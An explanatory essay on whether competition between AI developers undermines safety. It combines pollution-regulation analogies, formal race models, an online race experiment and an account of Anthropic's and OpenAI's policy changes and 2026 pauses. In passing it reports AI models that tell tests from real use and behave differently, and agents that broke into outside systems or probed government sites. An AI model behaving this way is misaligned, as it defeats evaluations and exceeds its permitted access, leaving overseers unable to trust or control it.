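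The pollution record supports one point made by Bengio and colleagues, that binding rules with real enforcement can reduce harm that polluters would otherwise impose on others. It does not guarantee that a particular rule is worth its cost. Air and water rules both addressed real externalities, but their benefits per dollar differed by a factor of 15. An AI rule could likewise address a real market failure and still be badly designed.

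### Whether governments race to the bottom

American supporters of national pollution laws have long argued that without them, states would weaken their standards to attract factories. Richard Revesz, a law professor, challenged this in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). Competition between sellers of ordinary goods usually benefits society, and he saw no general reason why competition between states should be different.

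*Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997) relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. A factory brings a state's residents higher wages and dirtier air. The state relaxes its pollution standard until the extra wages are no longer worth more to residents than the clean air they lose. Under the model's assumptions, that standard is also the best one for society. This result depends on the pollution staying inside the state and on how the state taxes business. A state that taxes factories at more than the cost of the services they use will set standards that are too lax in order to gain the revenue, and a state that undertaxes them will set standards that are too strict.

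Revesz adds that a national pollution rule may only shift the competition to other kinds of regulation. A state that can no longer attract factories with weak pollution standards might weaken its worker safety rules instead.

Researchers have since looked for the race in the behaviour of the states. Engel surveyed state environmental regulators and concluded that the race exists. The theory predicts that states relax enforcement to match laxer rivals but do not tighten it to match stricter ones. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) studied state enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000 and found that states responded to their economic rivals, but not in this lopsided way. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (Konisky and Woods) later examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and did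 find the predicted pattern. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) had already linked economic competition to the spread of state laws that forbid agencies to exceed federal standards.

The newer evidence strongly suggests that states sometimes loosen enforcement because their rivals do. It does not fully rebut Revesz's argument, because a state that loosens enforcement to match its rivals might still end up with the standard its residents prefer.

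He concedes that his argument is much weaker when pollution crosses a border, because one state then gets the jobs while another gets some of the damage. He accepts this as a sound reason for national rules if the states cannot bargain. Hilary Sigman found in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (2005) that water quality was about 4 per cent worse downstream of states that had authority to run their own Clean Water Act programmes, at an environmental cost of $17 million a year.

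AI developers resemble a state whose pollution crosses its border. They and their customers receive most of the immediate gains, while much of the harm can fall on people who had no part in the decision, so Revesz's defence of competition gives them little support. His warning about displaced competition does apply to them, however. If a law fixed only the amount of testing before a release, a developer in a hurry could save time on security or human checking instead.

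### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can measure pollution in a river repeatedly, so legislators can set a limit, see what happens and tighten it. American water suppliers, for example, violate drinking water standards more often each time the standards become stricter, and then gradually come to comply. The same kind of correction is possible for AI harms that occur often, such as fraud and abusive images. But there are no past measurements for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the first clear evidence could come too late.

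AI tests are a poor substitute for pollution samples because some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently. Volkswagen created a similar problem for pollution inspectors by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had done, but an AI developer may be as mistaken about its model as the inspector. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

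Pollution usually becomes less concentrated with distance from its source. American regulators relied on this before the Clean Water Act, summing up their approach as "the solution to pollution is dilution". But a fault in an AI model can be just as severe in every hospital and bank that uses the model, because they all run the same system. An AI regulator would have far fewer sources to watch, however, since only a few developers produce frontier models, while the United States has about 15,000 municipal sewage plants.

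AI also differs from a mill's waste in that outsiders may benefit from it. People downstream lose nothing when the waste is treated, whereas AI may help cure diseases and raise living standards, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2023, and developers will not capture all of that value. An activity with large benefits to outsiders can be smaller than society would want as well as too dangerous. The right response is to make it safer rather than simply reduce it, which favours rules on testing and security over a general tax on AI. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, however, slowing down may be the only precaution available.

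Finally, a safety discovery can protect everyone's systems, whereas a mill's treatment plant cleans only that mill's waste. Suppose one mill on the lake could pay 6 to invent a treatment that all three could use for free. If nobody else was going to invent it, the mill would pay 6 to avoid losing 9, and no rule would be needed. Each mill would still rather wait for another to do it, and on the river none would bother. The same reasoning suggests that developers worried about catastrophe will do some safety research without being forced to, and that public money for such research could achieve a lot. But using a discovery may take computing power and time even when the idea is free. Companies also have a reason to keep a discovery secret if it makes their model more useful to customers.

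## What formal models say about racing and safety

AI developers can choose how much safety to give up and how fast to go, and they can change course when they see what a rival does. Researchers use mathematical models to work out what follows from these choices. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Such a model can show that racing follows from certain goals and options, but not that real developers have those goals and options.

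### How a narrow lead makes a race dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team. A team that wins with s = 0.9 therefore runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

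Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival has two options:

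- Stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the rival can expect s(1 − e).
- Overtake. The rival has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and can expect almost s − D.

A trailing team gains by overtaking when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead must therefore keep its safety at or below D/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

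With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety can be at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader insisted on full safety, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.8, for an expected payoff of 0.8, compared with 0.2 if it stayed behind. If enmity were 0.4, the leader could raise its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 per cent.

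A longer lead gives a developer more room for caution, which is roughly Amodei's reason for wanting tighter export controls while American companies slow down. But controls might make the other side more hostile. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average outcome when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The table shows results from their formulas with µ = 2.

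| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. They were surprised to find that more information does too. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows it must cut corners on safety to stay ahead, whereas a team without that information cannot tell whether cutting safety slightly would make any difference.

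There are exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if each team knows every team's capability and 78 per cent if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

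The result on information is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open about their progress, but it rests partly on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a parameter for how decisive a small lead is. At 0 the winner is random, and at 5 a lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning. As the parameter grows, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent.

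One paper found that a race is less risky when competitors know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. Competitors who learn that they are far apart relax, while those who learn that they are close cut corners. The first effect outweighs the second when luck matters. The paper illustrates the danger of ignorance with the atomic bomb. The United States did not know how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

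### When safety needs no rule

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) treats safety as a yes-or-no choice. A SAFE developer takes precautions in every round of development. An UNSAFE one skips them and moves v times as fast, but with probability q suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who finish together share it.

Payoffs are measured per round, with the prize per round of a safe race set to 1, so finishing sooner counts as a gain. If the prize is so large and near that other income hardly matters, v = 1.5 and q = 0.6 give the following payoffs.

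| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a SAFE developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payoff to an UNSAFE developer | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so developers face the same problem as the hockey players. But changing the risk of a setback can remove the problem.

Two safe developers get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get v(1 − q)/2. Safety is therefore better for both if q > 1 − 1/v. Han and colleagues also assume that developers copy whichever strategy has been doing better. Safe behaviour then spreads only if its two payoffs in the table add up to more than the two unsafe payoffs, which requires q > 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, these two conditions divide races into three zones:

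- Above a 78 per cent risk of a setback, developers choose safety without any rule, because cutting corners is too likely to ruin them. Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would all be better off safe but end up unsafe. Rules are useful in this dilemma zone.
- Below 33 per cent, developers cut corners and are better off for it on average. In this innovation zone, a rule that enforced safety could make them worse off by delaying the prize.

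At the top of the dilemma zone, credible reassurance might be enough to get both developers to take precautions. At a 70 per cent risk, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival would get only 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe too, so each developer would be willing to take precautions if it could be sure that the other would. At 60 per cent, a developer would still gain by breaking a promise to take precautions.

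With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and win. But when the prize is far off, income from each round matters more, and an unsafe developer loses that income whenever it is caught. Han and colleagues found that this penalty can deter risk-taking that would have left the developers better off, so weaker monitoring would sometimes raise their average payoff.

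These findings only partly support the opponents of binding rules, because Han and colleagues count only the developers' welfare. At a 30 per cent risk of a setback, two unsafe developers together get 1.05 and two safe ones get 1. If cutting corners also harmed outsiders by more than 0.05 on average, society would be better off with safe developers, although both developers would still prefer to be unsafe.

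### How much a common rule might slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for hurrying and works out how much each could matter. Its numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of any company's abilities or the real risk of catastrophe.

The scenario covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among its customers, safety research and capability research, with a fixed share for capability research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety by the time its AI becomes dangerous. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

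Gan then asks how large a reduction in risk would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The answer, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle, depends on four quantities:

- N is the number of labs, here three.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the value a lab loses by waiting a month for its payoff. It is 0.25 per cent.
- k measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. It is 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
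- p is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, here 0.5.

A lab that arrives a month earlier gains r because it waits less, and k(N − 1)p/N because it is more likely to win. With these numbers it gains 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 per cent. If the lab waits a month instead, it removes only a third of the risk that all three labs would remove by waiting together, because each lab's own AI creates a third of the danger. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the risk by at least three times 2.75 per cent:

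Nr + k(N − 1)p = (3 × 0.25%) + (0.075 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month

Under a common rule, the labs arrive together and one of them wins the prize whatever the date. Each month of delay also brings the full reduction in risk. The safety gain needed to justify delay is then just r, or 0.25 per cent a month. A racing lab requires a gain 33 times as large.

(These percentages add up the risk in each month. A risk of 1 per cent a month for a year comes to 12 per cent on this measure, and means a chance of catastrophe of about 11 per cent.)

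| Scenario | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
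| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row with the 12-month limit is closest to current proposals. Häggström supposed that Amodei's compulsory waits might add a total of 12 to 18 months. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that added 12 months would achieve well under half of the risk reduction that an unlimited one could.

Awarding the prize by lottery would remove the contest for commercial leadership, which alone closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on which force Gan removes first. If Gan first removes the externality, by making each lab count all the risk that its own research creates, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. When Gan starts from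 a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, that average falls to 44 per cent, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

### What the scenario implies for current proposals

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In this model, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, rather than speeding up as people in the industry sometimes fear. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three.

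If labs published every capability finding immediately, this would slow them as much as a common rule, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for all of them. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Gan's model also covers only catastrophes in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the result does not account for criminals and terrorists who might use the published research.

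Requiring more safety research reduces risk less if labs respond by racing harder. In a model where every lab must raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less for their customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1 per cent.

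Gan applies this to the White House Accord. The Accord might lead the companies that signed it to spend more on safety, but each would still gain just as much by speeding up. The model cannot show how well the audits will work.

### How far to trust these numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set k so that this was their best choice. The scenario shows how much slower labs racing this fast would want to go together, and why. Because it rests on these assumptions, it is not evidence that real labs race this fast.

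Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because labs would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize to win. The survey figures are not directly comparable with this threshold, because the surveys were not specifically about a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier than average.

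The 69-month figure also depends on whose interests count. Gan's common rule is the one that best serves the labs as a group. It leaves out patients who would wait longer for a new medicine, so it understates the harm of delay. It also understates the benefit, because it leaves out everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm.

### When rivals restrain each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and never react to one another. Real companies watch their rivals and adjust, which can make restraint possible without a law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race at full speed, pause, or pace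 itself so that it never outruns safety.

Profits grow at rate a with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate b with its rival's. Let h be the risk of disaster per unit of time from racing, averaged over the race in a particular way. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms face one of three situations:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), they race. Both earn more by racing than by pacing, even allowing for the risk.
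- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If h is above (1 − g)a, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. A firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

With g = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which h is 0.9, between the two. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but each would race if it expected the other to. A public statement by AI employees, or a promise that rivals could check, might do the most good in this situation. A law might not be necessary if the firms trusted each other.

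Extreme danger restrains the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas the labs in Gan's scenario race despite a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The difference arises partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A firm that slows down can let its rival catch up, after which both have a reason to keep capability level with safety. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races on. On this reasoning, firms should agree to pace themselves early.

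Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new model, a firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress sooner. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists find that weak enough monitoring allows an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster is certain.

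Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to judge how hard they must compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an understanding. Evaluators who report how close two companies are could therefore make the race safer if the companies have an understanding to protect, and more dangerous if they don't.

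### Fewer firms, and rival states

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

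Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that the same pressure may explain why some companies ask for industry-wide rules while investing billions.

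Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan that a single firm can get its competitors to slow down. They expect competitors to do so if the firm can convincingly commit to going slowly. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, and by speeding up if it is small.

In both models, a rule that drove out smaller competitors might make the race safer, which is a problem for critics of regulatory capture. Neither result settles whether such a rule would be good policy. Gan's model, for example, has no prices, so it leaves out any harm to customers from weaker competition. Restricting computing power does not always make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when there are few firms, giving each more resources can reduce the risk, because the firms spend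 some of them on safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a state that is behind its rival and can either use a risky technology now or wait until it has caught up. It waits if the two are only moderately hostile, or if it is too weak to have much chance. If they are very hostile and it is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about close races, because their leader has no room for precautions when its lead, D, is zero. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the rival is willing to gamble.

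Stafford and colleagues also found that making the riskiest technologies safer can achieve less than expected, or even backfire, if states were avoiding those technologies because of the danger. The labs in Gan's scenario likewise use part of any safety improvement to go faster.

### Assumptions that drive the results

The most important assumption is that safety slows a team down at a fixed rate. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team loses one point of its score for each point of safety. If it lost only t points, perhaps because safety research also made the AI more useful, the maximum safety the leader could choose without losing first place would rise from D/e to D/(te), where D is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, that maximum would be 0.25 at t = 1 and 0.5 at t = 0.5. At t = 0.25 it would reach 1, which means taking every precaution.

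A race can therefore be intense and still do little harm to safety. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend steering research towards methods that give little advantage to those who take risks. None of these models can show how large t is for frontier AI, because the researchers assume a conflict between speed and safety. Han and colleagues, for example, define the unsafe developer as the faster one.

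In Gan's model, the harm from moving faster is that it leaves less time to learn about safety. If people learned nothing while they waited, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Gan also assumes that safety researchers learn at the same rate throughout the takeoff. If stronger AI helped them learn much faster, waiting with weaker AI would achieve less. Fudenberg and Koh go further and assume that firms cannot change the rate at which safety advances, so their results cover only how fast firms move, not whether they would spend too little on safety.

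The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh also assume that all competitors agree on how dangerous the race is, but real developers disagree. Suppose that, of the two firms whose boundaries were 0.5 and 1, one puts the risk at 0.3 and the other at 0.9. The confident firm sees no reason to pace itself. The worried firm would pace if its rival did, but its best response to a rival that will never slow down is to race as well. Better evidence about the danger could change the confident firm's mind, and a common rule could slow it down even if it remained unconvinced.

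## Whether competition has lowered safety in practice

Formal models can show when cutting corners on safety would benefit competitors, but real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers race each other for money. Han had earlier helped build the model that sorts races into compliance, dilemma and innovation zones.

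### An experiment with paired players

Each player represented a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each of the two players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

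Only the winner risked a setback, or both players if they tied. A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table shows calculated average earnings, in points, over nine rounds against a rival who always plays safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
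|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe (a tie) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe choice was enough to beat a safe rival, and it carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk was set at its highest. At every setting, players therefore benefited from being slightly less careful than their rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their two main preregistered predictions were that players would make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafely. Neither prediction held. Players made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent,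 where the figure was 64 per cent.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. If a rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would then be unsafe about 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. In the same analysis, however, among players who had just been unsafe themselves, those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

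In the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, neither the rival's last move nor the player's position quite reached statistical significance. The apparent reaction to a rival may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between pairs, and researchers would need to replicate the patterns in new data before drawing firm conclusions from them.

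Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can show only how people behave once they are in a race, not whether competition made them less safe. A player's setback harmed no one else, whereas an AI developer's mistake could harm millions of people who took no part in the decision. Players might have been more careful if strangers had shared the danger, or less careful if someone else had borne all of it. How people play for a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how executives behave with billions of dollars at stake. Han's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to superintelligence, although both researchers reported their failed predictions plainly.

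### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company policies offer more direct evidence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. However, Anthropic could always revoke it, and earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might revise it if other developers made no similar commitments.

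Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up its promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

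Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation with three parts:

- Tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not going to require the same precautions of everyone.
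- The strictest protections might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Ambiguous tests and impossible security standards would also trouble a developer with no rivals, but it could keep its promise by waiting and would lose mainly time and revenue. If a developer with rivals waits, a less careful one could take its place. Anthropic's explanation is therefore good evidence that competition made the promise harder to keep, though the company also had a commercial interest in dropping it, which would have sounded worse as a reason.

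An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still hold back because of what its competitors are doing. It covers "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
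| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out, and it is the situation that people who worry about racing fear most. Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. It first added this in April, when it called its changes mostly clarifications, and the wording remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

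Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. Under the July version of its policy, a model can qualify if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was a doubling, though its baseline may differ from the policy's. Much may therefore depend on how Anthropic writes and applies its own definition.

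The policy also allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway. If Anthropic uses this argument, it must compare its rivals' capabilities and precautions with its own in a risk report. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. These conditions make the reasoning easier to challenge, but they also make competition a formal consideration in safety decisions.

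None of this shows that Anthropic removed a safeguard from a model. In May 2025, it activated protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it found affordable and says it will maintain or improve. It did narrow a commitment that month by no longer requiring its security standard to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats did not call for such protection, and it did not mention competitors.

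### OpenAI's clause and shorter testing

OpenAI had addressed the same dilemma ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

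If several developers adopted such a clause, one careless release could loosen standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process, and the announcement would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

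Both accounts could be true. An automated test can cover in a day what once took a team weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because testing so often had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. But people often find unexpected behaviour only by using a model for a while, and automation helps less with that. The report is the most direct public evidence of a company cutting corners because of competition, but it relies on anonymous sources.

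### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems in several incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI responded on 18 August with its first pause. The company had also been worried by the cyber abilities of an unreleased model, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names as Astra. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety.

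Anthropic paused training as well. Some in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' statement on pacing, which both companies had endorsed within hours, as Fortune (2026) reported in early September. Both companies also asked METR to review their incidents. Roon, a commentator many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

OpenAI's next pause was also reactive. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

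These pauses count against the simplest version of the racing argument, that no developer can hold back unless its rivals do too. OpenAI paused twice without a law or a binding agreement with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, between the two pauses, Altman told staff OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other labs. After another incident, OpenAI paused without waiting for them.

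But each of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks or less and followed a failure that was already embarrassing. Continuing would have brought bad publicity and possibly regulation. The August pause also did little to keep Astra from customers. By 11 September they were using it so heavily that, to save computing power, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free computing power for customers, so it may hurt a company less than it appears to.

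Anthropic's delay in November is stronger counter-evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks and might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

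Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the delay differently, writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A developer that delays only a release can still use the model to build its successor, so it gives up customers but little of its lead.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement. Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company, though other parts of Amodei's essay may also have affected the price. Anthropic was also under pressure from its critics. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe AI company. A company that many regard as the leader can also delay for six weeks more easily than one that is trying to catch up.

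Developers have held back models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. More recently, Anthropic withheld Mythos.

Companies also disclose more about safety than they did in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, as one would expect in a race to the top. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. But state law now requires some disclosure. Greater openness also makes safety trends harder to judge, because a rise in reported incidents may mean that companies are hiding fewer of them.

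### How experts rank competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts rated the harm they expected from 24 risks over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 5.

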